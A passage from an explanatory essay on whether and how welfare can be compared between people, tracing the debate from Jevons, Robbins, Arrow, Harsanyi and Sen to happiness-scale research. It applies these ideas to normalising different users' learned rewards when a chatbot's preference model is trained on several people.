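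For example, suppose system X gives gains of 30 and −1, system Y gives gains of 2 and 1, and the developer treats any gain below 0.1 as 0.1. X scores 3 and Y scores 2. If user 2's learned rewards were twice as large, X would still score 3, because user 2's loss would still count as 0.1, but Y would score 4 and come first. The ranking therefore depends on the scale of user 2's rewards, which measuring gains from a baseline was supposed to avoid.

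Using each person's least favourite response as the baseline preserves the ranking under rescaling, but the result still depends on which responses are on the list.

### Whether the Nash score is still a compromise

Elokda and colleagues argue that the Nash score can't be called a good trade-off between fairness and efficiency, as it often is, without assuming comparable utilities. R's rewards of (4.5, 4.5) look more equal than P's (10, 1). But if user 2's scale has no meaning, we can multiply user 2's rewards by 10, which changes R's rewards to (4.5, 45) and P's to (10, 10). We then can't say which response is more equal, or how much equality the Nash score gains by giving up some of the total.

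Elokda and colleagues conclude that the Nash score expresses fairness and efficiency together instead of trading one for the other. Their argument depends on decisions being repeated. Suppose two drivers compete for a fast lane every day and have the same average urgency, but one is often in a hurry and the other rarely is. Giving the second driver priority on those rare urgent days helps that driver a great deal, and the first can have the lane at other times. This requires comparing each driver's good days with that same driver's bad days, but not judging whose emergencies matter more. A chatbot could similarly favour Ana and Ben each on the prompts that matter most to them.

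The approach helps much less when there is only one decision. If two drivers want one place in the lane and the one who misses it gains nothing, the lottery with the highest Nash score is a coin toss. This is true even if one driver is going to hospital and the other to a film, because the size of each driver's gain doesn't affect which lottery scores highest. Elokda and colleagues accept that scale invariance often leads to random allocation in single decisions. They also allow extra weight for some people, such as emergency carers, but that requires judging how those people's needs compare with others'.

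This is a problem for anyone who favours the Nash score both because rescaling a person's reward does not change its rankings and because it protects people who get little. If rewards are not comparable between people, a small number does not show that someone is badly off. The score can still ensure that everyone gains something over the baseline, and it balances people's gains in proportion, but it cannot show who most needs help.

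Caradonna and Raines show that the Nash score can be a utilitarian sum if each person's utility is measured by the logarithm of their gain. A planner could use this unit as a standard to justify adding utilities together, but Caradonna and Raines do not claim that it measures what people feel. On this view, the Nash score weighs people's interests against each other at a fixed rate, counting equal proportional changes in their gains equally. Developers could defend that rate as a fair way to treat people whose feelings nobody can compare, but it provides no evidence about who cares more.

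## Why have economists disagreed about comparing welfare between people?

In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), William Stanley Jevons described the multiplier that Ana's and Ben's choices do not determine. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, but that nobody could discover the difference if the ratio was the same for every kind of feeling.

Jevons thought economists could measure feelings by how they move people to buy, sell and work, just as physicists measure gravity by how it moves a pendulum. If a shopper stops after two pounds of sugar, economists can infer that a little more would bring the shopper about as much pleasure as keeping the money it would cost. But this compares two feelings in the same person. Jevons saw no way to compare feelings in different minds and no need to, because each person weighs their motives only against their own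 other motives. Comparisons within one person are enough to explain what people buy, but a government deciding whom to tax has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had already noticed the problem. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes him comparing the addition of different people's happiness to adding 20 apples to 20 pears. Bentham went on to defend the addition as a fiction that political reasoning cannot do without.

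In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can notice. Each increase would count the same, whoever felt it. He imagined an instrument that recorded a person's pleasure from moment to moment, so that an observer could add up happiness over time and across people. He conceded that nobody could prove the increases equal. Yew-Kwang Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses the same unit to defend comparing welfare between people. By this measure, someone who can distinguish 20 steps between misery and bliss has twice the range of someone who can distinguish 10, but noticing finer differences may not mean feeling more. Edgeworth also thought that people with a greater capacity for pleasure should have more to enjoy, and suggested this could justify privileges for the well-born and for men.

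### Robbins and the status of comparisons

By the 1920s, economists such as Arthur Pigou were using utility to argue for redistribution. They reasoned that an extra pound means less to someone who already has many, so moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one should raise total welfare. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) replied that this argument conflates the claim that a pound means less to a person as they grow richer with the claim that a pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Robbins argued that if A and B each insist they would enjoy £1,000 more than the other would, no observation can settle it, and even a blood test would not measure their satisfaction.

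Robbins returned to the subject in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), with a story about an official who explained Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathize with the Brahmin, but could not see how evidence would refute him. Edgeworth's remarks about the well-born show that the worry was realistic.

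Robbins was replying to the economist Roy Harrod, who had pointed out that the objection would rule out much else, even recommending free trade. Repealing the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on grain, helped people who bought bread but hurt landlords, so an economist could not recommend repeal without comparing the two groups' welfare. Robbins answered that economists may recommend policies on the assumption that everyone has the same capacity for satisfaction, provided they admit that the assumption is an ethical one. He called the practical implications of his differences with Harrod "very slender". Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, describes a group of economists who thought comparisons were normative but still accepted them as a basis for policy. Robbins's position in 1938 fits that description well.

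Robbins's essay had drawn a sharper line between economics and ethics. In *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, Mongin (2008) says Robbins defended this line with Max Weber's idea that a science can study means without judging ends, and David Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is". Mongin argues that neither supports such a strong conclusion. An economist can work out which tax follows from giving poor people's income double weight without endorsing that weight. Hume's principle prevents anyone from deducing that Ben should have the painkiller from "Ben is in more pain than Ana" alone, but it leaves open whether that comparison is a fact.

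### Why demand theory needed only rankings

Economists also found they could explain purchases without measuring even one person's utility. Suppose a shopper has £12 to spend on tea and coffee, which each cost £1 a unit, and the shopper's utility is the amount of tea multiplied by the amount of coffee. The best choice is six units of each, and it stays the best if we square the utility or take its logarithm, because neither changes the order of the options.

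Yet with the amount of coffee fixed, each additional unit of tea adds the same utility under the product, more each time under its square, and less each time under its logarithm. Purchases can show how much coffee the shopper would give up for a little more tea, which is the same in all three versions, but not whether the shopper's marginal utility (the utility added by one more unit) is falling.

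In 1934, John Hicks and Roy Allen, following earlier work by Vilfredo Pareto, rebuilt demand theory on the rates at which a person will trade one good for another. This removed a second premise from the argument for redistribution, that a pound means less to someone as they grow richer. If purchases cannot show this, the argument fails even if welfare can be compared between people.

*Values in Economic Science* describes eliminating comparisons between people as a central innovation of the "new welfare economics", which began in 1939. Nicholas Kaldor and Hicks proposed calling a policy an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. If the winners do pay, nobody loses and no comparison is necessary. But Kaldor and Hicks required only that compensation be possible. If bread buyers gain £2 million, landlords lose £1 million and no money changes hands, calling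 the result an improvement treats a landlord's pound as no more important than a bread buyer's, which in effect compares money instead of welfare.

Arrow applied the ordinal approach to collective decisions in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). He held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. Even if each person's utility were measurable, he argued, someone would still have to choose one scale for each person from infinitely many, and that choice would be a value judgement. His impossibility theorem therefore considers only rules based on individuals' rankings of the options. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) traces this restriction to Paul Samuelson's positivist idea of a meaningful concept. It argues that the restriction led economists to treat the theorem as a disturbing paradox and left them without an accepted way to describe richer information about utility.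 Arrow was less hostile to utilitarianism than the theorem may suggest. Caradonna and Raines quote him as saying in 1987, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add."

### Utility from choices under risk

Meanwhile, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had again used numbers to measure the strength of a person's preferences. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944, with a proof in the 1947 edition), they considered a person who can rank all lotteries consistently and whose ranking has no sudden jumps as the probabilities change. They also required what economists now call independence. If Ana prefers lottery p to lottery q, she must still prefer p after we mix each with a third lottery r in the same proportion. For example, if she prefers exemptions to expansion in the plan for car-free streets, she must prefer a coin toss between exemptions and the present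 streets to a coin toss between expansion and the present streets.

Under these conditions there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks every lottery as Ana does, and her choices fix everything about it except the unit and the zero. The sizes of gaps also acquire a meaning in behaviour, which Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, writes as

$$u(A')-u(A) > u(B')-u(B) \;\iff\; \tfrac12 u(A')+\tfrac12 u(B) > \tfrac12 u(B')+\tfrac12 u(A)$$

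If Ana prefers a coin toss between A′ and B to one between B′ and A, then moving from A to A′ is a bigger step for her than moving from B to B′. We could not have learned this from her purchases of tea and coffee.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used these numbers to argue for adding up. His theorem has three assumptions. Each person's preferences between lotteries meet the conditions for expected utility. So do the preferences of an observer who ranks lotteries on behalf of society. Finally, the observer respects unanimity, being indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent and, in the stronger version, preferring one lottery to another if somebody prefers it and nobody objects. The observer's utility must then be

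$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x) + c$$

where each weight $w_i$ is positive and c is a constant.

If each person has the same expected utility under two lotteries, everyone is indifferent between them, so the observer is too. The observer's expected utility W therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two. W is also halfway between its two values, because the observer follows expected utility as well. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. A function with this property has no curvature, so W must be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant.

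For example, suppose an observer ranks outcomes by the product of people's utilities, and the possible outcomes for two people are (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4). The products are 9, 9 and 16, so the observer ranks (4, 4) first. An observer who follows expected utility must also rank a coin toss between the other two below (4, 4), because either result of the toss is ranked lower. But the toss gives each person an expected utility of 5, so both prefer it to (4, 4). The observer must either overrule them or give up expected utility. Developers who multiply people's expected rewards, as in the earlier discussion of averaging, in effect give up expected utility.

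Two assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem, independence and respect for unanimity, can reasonably be questioned. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that society may be indifferent about which of two people receives a benefit and still think it fairer to toss a coin than to give it to one of them outright. Independence rules this out because it requires a lottery between two equally good outcomes to be exactly as good as either. Respecting unanimity can be a mistake when people agree only because their beliefs differ. If two people both want a duel because each is 80 per cent sure of winning, at least one of them is wrong, and an observer has little reason to defer to them. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this case by assuming that everyone assigns the same probabilities. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2017) reviews several objections of both kinds.

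### What the sum adds up

Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers predict choices between lotteries, and he saw no reason to think they also measure how well off someone is.

Suppose welfare can be measured independently of people's gambles, and that Ana and Ben are both cautious, so the utility revealed by their gambles is the square root of their welfare. One policy gives them welfare of 64 and 1, and another gives them 25 each. The first has more total welfare, 65 against 50. But the utilities are 8 and 1 under the first policy and 5 each under the second, so the sum in Harsanyi's theorem, with equal weights, favours the second by 10 to 9. Adding the square roots gives extra weight to whoever has less, which a classical utilitarian would reject.

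Weymark, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, added that the sum's linear form depends on a convention. Expected utility theory starts from a ranking, and we don't have to represent that ranking by numbers whose expected value we take. If we square all the numbers, we can describe the same preferences, but the observer's formula is no longer a simple sum. Sen and Weymark therefore object that Harsanyi proved something about a way of writing down preferences rather than about welfare.

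The weights are a separate problem. In the earlier example, utilities of 100, 90 and 0 describe Ben's choices between street plans just as well as 10, 9 and 0. An observer who gives Ben a weight of 1 on the larger scale gives him a weight of 10 on the smaller one, and ranks every plan the same way. We can always choose scales that make every weight equal 1, so the result may look like ordinary utilitarianism, but the observer has to supply those scales because people's choices do not determine them. Greaves defends Harsanyi against the other objection but accepts this one, and concludes that the theorem establishes at most a weighted utilitarianism.

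Harsanyi replied impatiently to Sen that anyone who accepts the three assumptions must choose policies by a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and that doing so while refusing to call those utilities welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen had already given his side in 1976, in an imaginary dialogue. One speaker complains that he cannot relate the other's welfare numbers to observed behaviour. The other agrees, and says that the numbers reflect his own views of people's welfare levels and the gaps between them. He adds that the first speaker's comparisons between people have no better basis in behaviour.

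Greaves thinks the disagreement is largely about words. Before decision theory, she argues, people could say which of two lives was better, but "well-being" did not refer to one numerical measure. If that is right, Harsanyi gave the word a precise meaning rather than confusing two things that were already distinct. In the example above, there would have been no fact about whether Ana's welfare was 64 or 8 until someone chose a measure.

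Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen from his own premises. They start with an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up an independent measure of welfare, as Bentham would have. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries without violating Harsanyi's conditions. Given enough variety in the outcomes, they prove that the welfare numbers must match the von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers, except for the choice of zero and unit. Any other observer who meets the conditions will therefore maximise a weighted sum of welfare.

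The assumption about extending the ranking carries most of the weight, because it fails in the example with square roots. The classical utilitarian prefers welfare of (64, 1) to (25, 25), and prefers (1, 64) to (25, 25) as well, so a coin toss between the first two must also be better than (25, 25). But Ana and Ben each get an expected utility of 4.5 from the toss and 5 from the equal outcome, so both would refuse it. A classical utilitarian could say that they are being too cautious for their own good, and overrule them. Harsanyi would not. The dispute then turns on whether people's attitudes to risk should decide how much a benefit counts, and neither theorem can settle that. (Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, later granted that a defence of Harsanyi by John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he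 and Sen had ignored, but he still found the defence inadequate on normative grounds.)

### Ordinary judgements and shared psychology

People compare welfare constantly, and none of this shows that such comparisons are impossible. Harsanyi describes having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. If we are confident that it did not, we have compared welfare between people. We can do this without knowing the exact unit of each person's welfare. Even if Nero had gained a thousand times as much as the average Roman lost, the total loss across several hundred thousand Romans would have been greater.

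According to the 1998 *Award ceremony speech* for Sen's Nobel Prize, economists who avoid comparing welfare between people cannot draw any interesting conclusions about inequality. Nero is an easy case, though, and our confidence may come partly from thinking him wicked. Most policy disputes involve smaller differences between gains and losses, where everyday judgement helps much less.

Arrow suggested making the judgement more precise through what he called extended sympathy. We ask whether it would be better to be Ana under one policy or Ben under another, rather than how much pleasure is in Ben's mind. This requires imagining having Ben's tastes as well as his income, since a vegetarian who imagines eating Ben's steak with their own tastes learns little about how good the meal is for Ben. These answers compare levels of welfare, which the maximin score requires.

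People may disagree about whose life they would rather have. A scholar might rather be a poor scholar than a contented millionaire who never reads, and the millionaire might think the reverse. It is then unclear whether they disagree about who is better off or are reporting what each of them values. The natural remedy is to add more of what makes people differ to the description of each life, until nothing is left to disagree about. Arrow was uneasy about this because it reduces a person to a list of qualities and seems to deny their individuality.

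Harsanyi put the list of qualities into a formula. If $A_i$ is a person's situation and $R_i$ describes the upbringing, genes and experience that shape their tastes, their utility is

$$U_i = V(A_i, R_i)$$

The function V represents psychological laws that are the same for everyone. We know these laws very imperfectly, so Harsanyi expected us to make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. But he pointed out that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He accepted that some cases might be hopeless. If a group of people claimed to love an esoteric kind of abstract art that didn't move him, he might have no way to tell whether they enjoyed it greatly or were deceiving themselves.

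Choices alone cannot identify V. If we multiply V by any positive number that depends on $R_i$, it still predicts the same choices for each person, including choices between lotteries. One version of the law could therefore make people with a certain upbringing ten times as sensitive as everyone else, as the Brahmin claimed to be. Harsanyi had answered this in 1955. He argued that when two people behave alike in every relevant way we can observe, it is gratuitous to suppose a hidden difference between them, and that scientists reject such assumptions in every other field. This is a good reply to the Brahmin and to Jevons's mind with a thousand times the sensitivity. It helps less when two people visibly differ, because we must then decide which differences in behaviour are signs of stronger feeling. Someone who complains loudly may be suffering more or may just complain more readily.

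Harsanyi also showed that someone who accepts von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and compares levels of welfare between people cannot easily avoid comparing differences too. If we judge that Ana in one situation is exactly as well off as Ben in another, and can match them again at a higher level, then Ana's gain between her two situations must equal Ben's gain between his. Each person's choices already reveal the relative sizes of their own gains and losses, so this one equality lets us compare all of Ana's with all of Ben's. Marking the freezing and boiling points of water on two thermometers lets us compare their scales in the same way. Someone who recognises only rankings can still compare levels without comparing differences.

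### Comparisons as ethical choices

Other economists accept that comparisons are ethical judgements and conclude that economists should state them openly. Fleurbaey and Hammond (2004), in *Interpersonally comparable utility*, defend such a view, and Caradonna and Raines report a broad consensus that any systematic method of comparison needs outside normative judgements. On this view, a health service that would give Ben an hour of a nurse's time rather than give Ana two hours has judged that his hour matters more than her two. It does not first have to discover any further fact about their minds.

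This explains how comparisons can have a meaning without anyone observing another person's mind. But if Ben's hour counts for more only because the service would choose him, the service cannot justify choosing him by saying that his hour counts for more. It can still use the judgement to check its other decisions for consistency. The service might also favour Ben because he would benefit more, because he is worse off and it gives priority to people who are, or for both reasons. A utilitarian sum counts only how much he would benefit, so the service would have to separate the two reasons before using its choices to set the units.

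### Distributional weights

In practice, governments have never stopped comparing. A cost–benefit analysis usually adds up what people would pay for a project and subtracts its costs, counting every pound equally. The alternative is to give each person's pounds a distributional weight, often

$$\left(\frac{\text{median income}}{\text{person's income}}\right)^{\eta}$$

where η measures how fast the value of money falls as income rises. The British Treasury's *Green Book* (2022) uses 1.3 for η. With a median income of £30,000, a pound then counts for about 2.5 to someone with £15,000 and about 0.4 to someone with £60,000. A project that gives the poorer person £100 and costs the richer one £300 loses £200 on the ordinary calculation, but has a weighted gain of 246 against a weighted loss of 122. In the United States, federal guidance issued in 2023 permitted similar weights with η at 1.4, but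 the government withdrew it in 2025.

The formula leaves out the differences between people that troubled Jevons. It assumes that two people with the same income get the same benefit from an extra pound, even if one of them is disabled and has much higher costs. Some economists estimate η from how people gamble and insure, which is open to Sen's objection that caution about risk may not measure welfare. The Treasury's figure comes from *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), in which Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell compared incomes with survey answers about happiness.

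### The dispute over happiness scales

A typical survey asks people how satisfied they are with their lives from 0 to 10, or whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Researchers then compare averages. For this to work, each answer must mean the same thing for different people, and researchers must make an assumption about how far apart the answers are.

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, showed that which group has the higher average happiness can depend on the distances we assume between survey answers. Suppose that in town A, 20 per cent of people say they are not too happy, 50 per cent pretty happy and 30 per cent very happy, while in town B the figures are 10, 75 and 15 per cent. If we score the answers 0, 1 and 2, A has the higher average, 1.10 against 1.05. If the people who say they are not too happy are miserable, and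 we score their answer −2, B has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.70. Both scorings put the answers in the same order, and the survey records only that order.

Statisticians often assume instead that happiness follows a normal distribution within each group, and that the answers divide it into intervals. Bond and Lang proved that this does not rescue the ranking unless both groups have exactly the same spread. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, stretching the upper part of the scale by taking the exponential of everyone's happiness gives an average of

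$$e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

If group A has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, A is happier on average on the original scale, but B is happier on the stretched scale, with a mean of 2.05 compared with 1.82 for A. Both scales fit the answers equally well. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known areas of happiness research, including the effects of income, unemployment and marriage, and found that plausible changes of scale could reverse the standard result in every one.

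Some replies argue that the required changes of scale are not very plausible. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, argued that a reversal usually requires people to use the scale very unevenly, while psychological evidence suggests that they space their answers roughly equally. In German data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they tested. Le-Yu Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*, recommended comparing medians, since stretching the scale cannot change which of two medians is higher. This avoids having to know the distances between points on the scale, but it doesn't give the total, which a utilitarian needs.

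In *Happy Times* (2023), Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used the time people took to answer survey questions about their happiness. Someone whose happiness is close to the border between two answers should take longer to choose, so response times give some information about where people lie within the range each answer covers. The usual statistical assumptions failed in some cases, but the evidence mostly supported the conclusions researchers had drawn from them.

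Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022), in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, compared people's scores for their feelings with what they did afterwards, using about 700,000 observations from three countries over four decades. People who gave lower scores to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave, and the likelihood rose in nearly a straight line as scores fell. A single number for feelings also predicted these actions better than a combined set of economic and social facts about the person. Such a regular pattern would be surprising if people chose their numbers arbitrarily.

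A straight line between scores and departures still does not prove that the steps are equal in welfare, because leaving a job also depends on savings and on what other work is available. These studies also mainly address the shape of a scale that respondents share, while Bond and Lang's tests consistently rejected the assumption that different groups use the answers in the same way. The pattern in the averages also cannot rule out the possibility Jevons raised, that some people feel things more strongly than others. A person who felt everything twice as strongly as someone else, and who marked each answer relative to the best and worst they had known, would give the same scores and might leave the same jobs.

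## What could serve as a common unit for different people's rewards?

To add up two users' learned rewards, a developer needs to know how much a unit of user 2's reward counts relative to a unit of user 1's, and the users' choices cannot supply this rate. Every proposal for a common unit is a way of setting it. With the earlier rewards of (10, 1) for P, (6, 4) for Q and (4.5, 4.5) for R, P has the highest sum if the rate is below 4/3, Q if it is between 4/3 and 3, and R if it is above 3.

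### The same range for everyone

One method rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, then adds them up. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave an axiomatic argument for this rule in 1999 and called it relative utilitarianism. User 1's rewards run from 4.5 to 10, so Q's rescaled utility is 1.5/5.5, or 0.27. For user 2, it is 3/3.5, or 0.86. Q's total is 1.13, while P and R each total 1.

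*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that this stops people from gaining influence by reporting enormous numbers. They can still lie about the options in between. If user 1 claims that Q is as bad as R, Q's total falls to 0.86, and P and R tie for first place.

To derive the rule, Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from Harsanyi's theorem, which leaves people's weights open. They require the ranking to treat people alike, and they require that removing a "comparable" option not change how the others are ranked. An option is comparable if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the remaining options, which means it lies between each person's best and worst remaining options. A person's weight can then depend only on the distance between their best and worst options.

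That condition still allows extreme options to change the ranking. Suppose the list also includes S, worth (−20, 1), which nobody would choose. User 1's range grows from 5.5 to 30, so user 1's preference for P over R shrinks from 1 to 0.18. The totals are now 1 for P, 1.72 for Q and 1.82 for R, so R wins. Adding an option that user 1 would hate has reduced user 1's influence over the choice among the ordinary responses. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, note that Arrow raised this problem in 1951. Dhillon and Mertens avoided it by assuming a fixed list that includes each person's best and worst possible alternatives.

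Peitler and Schlag use a case of five kindergarten children to show why options that aren't available might matter. Four of the children would get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. With only two options, equal range gives each child's favourite a value of 1 and the other a value of 0, which amounts to majority voting, so x wins by four to one. If the comparison also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one toy is a tiny part of their range and y wins. Peitler and Schlag give axioms both for normalising over the available options and for normalising over all possible options.

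Neither a list of all possible replies nor a list of the replies on offer works well for setting a chatbot's reward scale. The worst possible reply to a question about taxes might be advice that bankrupts the user. If the scale included that reply, all ordinary replies would sit near the top, and each user's influence would depend on how much they would mind being bankrupt. A list of the replies on offer is easier to write, but then whoever picks the candidates also affects how much each user counts.

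### The same variance for everyone

Sen objected in 1970 that equal range isn't uniquely fair, since one could just as well set each person's worst option to 0 and make their utilities add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, quote the objection and argue that equal variance is fairer than either rule. The three rules set different rates in the example.

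| Rule | User 2's unit counts for | Highest sum | Highest sum with S on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards as given | 1 | P | P |
| Worst at 0, utilities add up to 1 | 1.08 | P | R |
| Equal variance | 1.50 | Q | R |
| Equal range | 1.57 | Q | R |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mainly discuss how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, but they apply the same mathematics to people. They want to give everyone "equal say". Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no say, so they measure a person's say by how far their utilities are from complete indifference. With n options and ordinary (Euclidean) distance, this is

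$$\min_c \sqrt{\sum_x (u_i(x)-c)^2} = \sqrt{n}\,\sigma_i$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the person's utilities. Giving everyone the same distance therefore gives everyone the same variance. Other measures of distance lead to other rules. If only the largest departure from indifference counts, the result is equal range.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer an argument from voting power, which they measure by how much a small increase in someone's weight would improve the expected outcome in that person's own view. Only equal variance makes this improvement the same for everyone. If we count only the chance of changing the outcome, and ignore how much the change matters to the person, we get a different rule. They prefer equal variance because it follows from what they consider the most natural version of both arguments.

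Their main objection to equal range is that it favours people who sort options into two classes. Suppose Ben finds five of ten responses acceptable (1) and five unacceptable (0). Ana loves one response (1), hates another (0), and values the other eight at about 0.5. Both have a range of 1, but Ben has far more influence over choices among the eight. Equal variance would make Ana's differences, relative to Ben's, about 2.2 times as large as they are under equal range. One could reply that Ben should have more influence there, because Ana hardly minds which of the eight she gets.

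Under equal variance, adding near-copies of an option can change the result. Suppose x is worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, y is worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and z is worth 0 to both. Then x and y tie. If a developer adds a reworded copy of x, Ana's standard deviation rises from 0.47 to 0.50 and Ben's falls to 0.43, so y wins. Chatbots often produce such near-copies, so a developer would need to decide how to weight similar responses.

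Normalising separately for each decision can also lead to cycles. If three users rank the options x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y, then any method that reduces to majority voting on pairs chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method of this kind can produce cycles. They prefer to normalise over all the decisions a person might face. This also lets some decisions matter more to that person than others, but it is much harder to calculate.

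An equal say may be fair even if people's stakes differ. Ana might use a chatbot to write limericks while Ben uses it to manage a chronic illness, and equal variance would still give their preferences the same typical strength. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three reasons to normalise, without choosing between them. One might believe that people's utilities really do have the same spread, think it fair to treat them as if they did, or need some way to reach agreement because there is no fact about how they compare. Only the first reason would make the total a measure of welfare.

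Developers can also build in a common unit without meaning to compare people. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked each participant about 40 questions to learn how they weighed aims such as survival after a transplant and deaths on the waiting list. A person's answers don't determine the overall size of their weights, so the method makes either the weights or their squares add up to 1, whichever is more convenient.

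Scaling each person's weights so that they add up to 1, or so that their squares do, leaves that person's preferences unchanged, but the choice can affect whether a policy raises or lowers the total across people. Suppose one person cares equally about two aims, another cares only about the first, and a policy would lower the first by 1 point and raise the second by 2.7. The policy's total effect is −0.15 if each person's weights add up to 1, and +0.20 if the squares add up to 1.

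### The same noise for everyone

Edgeworth's idea of counting every barely noticeable increase in pleasure equally has a modern version. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, start from an example by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in coffee, so a drinker is indifferent between any number of grains and one more, but the same drinker may strongly prefer a spoonful to none. Person i therefore prefers x to y only if the difference exceeds a threshold:

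$$u_i(x)-u_i(y) > \delta_i$$

Psychologists usually set the just-noticeable difference at the point where a person picks the larger of two quantities 75 per cent of the time. The number of just-noticeable differences between two options then measures how strongly a person prefers one of them, and we can infer that number from ordinary choices alone.

Argenziano and Gilboa's main axiom, Consistency, covers changes that affect only one person. Society must prefer such a change exactly when that person does. Suppose Ana's utility rises by exactly one threshold and nobody else's changes. She is on the border of noticing, so society must be on the border of its own threshold, δ₀. The same is true for Ben, whatever Ana has. Each threshold that anyone gains therefore adds δ₀ to society's utility. For allocations that are a whole number of thresholds apart for each person,

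$$u_0 = c+\sum_i \frac{\delta_0}{\delta_i}\,u_i$$

This agrees with some common moral judgements. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres from a parking space, while other drivers may not. A starving person notices ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day would hardly notice another dollar.

However, Consistency includes the ethical assumption that society should be no more sensitive to a person's gains than that person is. Without this half of the axiom, society could give some people's thresholds extra weight and would not have to add utilities. Argenziano and Gilboa sum up the principle as "one person, one jnd".

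They also discuss a case where the rule seems unfair. A connoisseur notices many differences between a fine wine and a cheap one, and a layperson notices few, so the rule gives the fine wine to the connoisseur, who may have developed a refined palate only because they were rich. They propose counting future thresholds too. If the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine, it may be worth giving them some now. This helps only if people can learn, and it still favours those who learn most easily.

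A reward model that uses the same consistency parameter, β, for everyone makes a similar assumption. If β is 1, everyone's threshold is log 3, or about 1.1 units, which is the difference in reward at which a user picks the better response 75 per cent of the time. Freedman fits rewards this way, and many guarantees about what a pooled reward model maximises also assume a common β.

Suppose one user picks x over y 95 per cent of the time and another picks y over x 60 per cent of the time. With a common β of 1, their reward gaps are

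$$\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 2.94 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{0.60}{0.40}\approx 0.41$$

The first user's preference therefore counts about seven times as much as the second's. But if the second user's β is a seventh of the first's, perhaps because they are reading quickly or in a second language, the two users care roughly equally. If β is even lower for the second user, that user cares more and y should win. We cannot tell from choices between x and y which of these cases is true.

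Whether people notice a difference is also a worse guide to their welfare for chatbots than for parking spaces, because a chatbot user may miss a mistake that matters a great deal, such as the subtle medical error described earlier.

### Money and other shared goods

*Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives an example in which money seems to be the right unit. If one person would pay $100 for an item and another would pay $50, it seems reasonable to give it to the first. A rule that ignores the scale of each person's utility would treat them as if both would pay $50. When utilities are amounts people would pay, economists call their sum surplus.

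The distributional weights described earlier, which Hammitt (2026) discusses in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, correct for differences in what a dollar is worth to different people. But the common unit then becomes whatever the analyst used to set the weights, rather than the dollar.

Whitfill and Slocum adjust stated payments by standard deviation, which replaces dollars with equal-variance units. They report that the combined amounts form a smooth distribution with a single peak, and take this as a sign that mixing the labellers caused no trouble. But this shape is little evidence that the units are equal across labellers, because the adjustment itself gives every labeller the same spread.

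Another approach is money-metric utility, the smallest budget that would make a household as well off at fixed reference prices as it is now. Caradonna and Raines quote Paul Samuelson's 1974 warning that adding up these figures to measure welfare is a "perversion" and that "any such temptation should be resisted".

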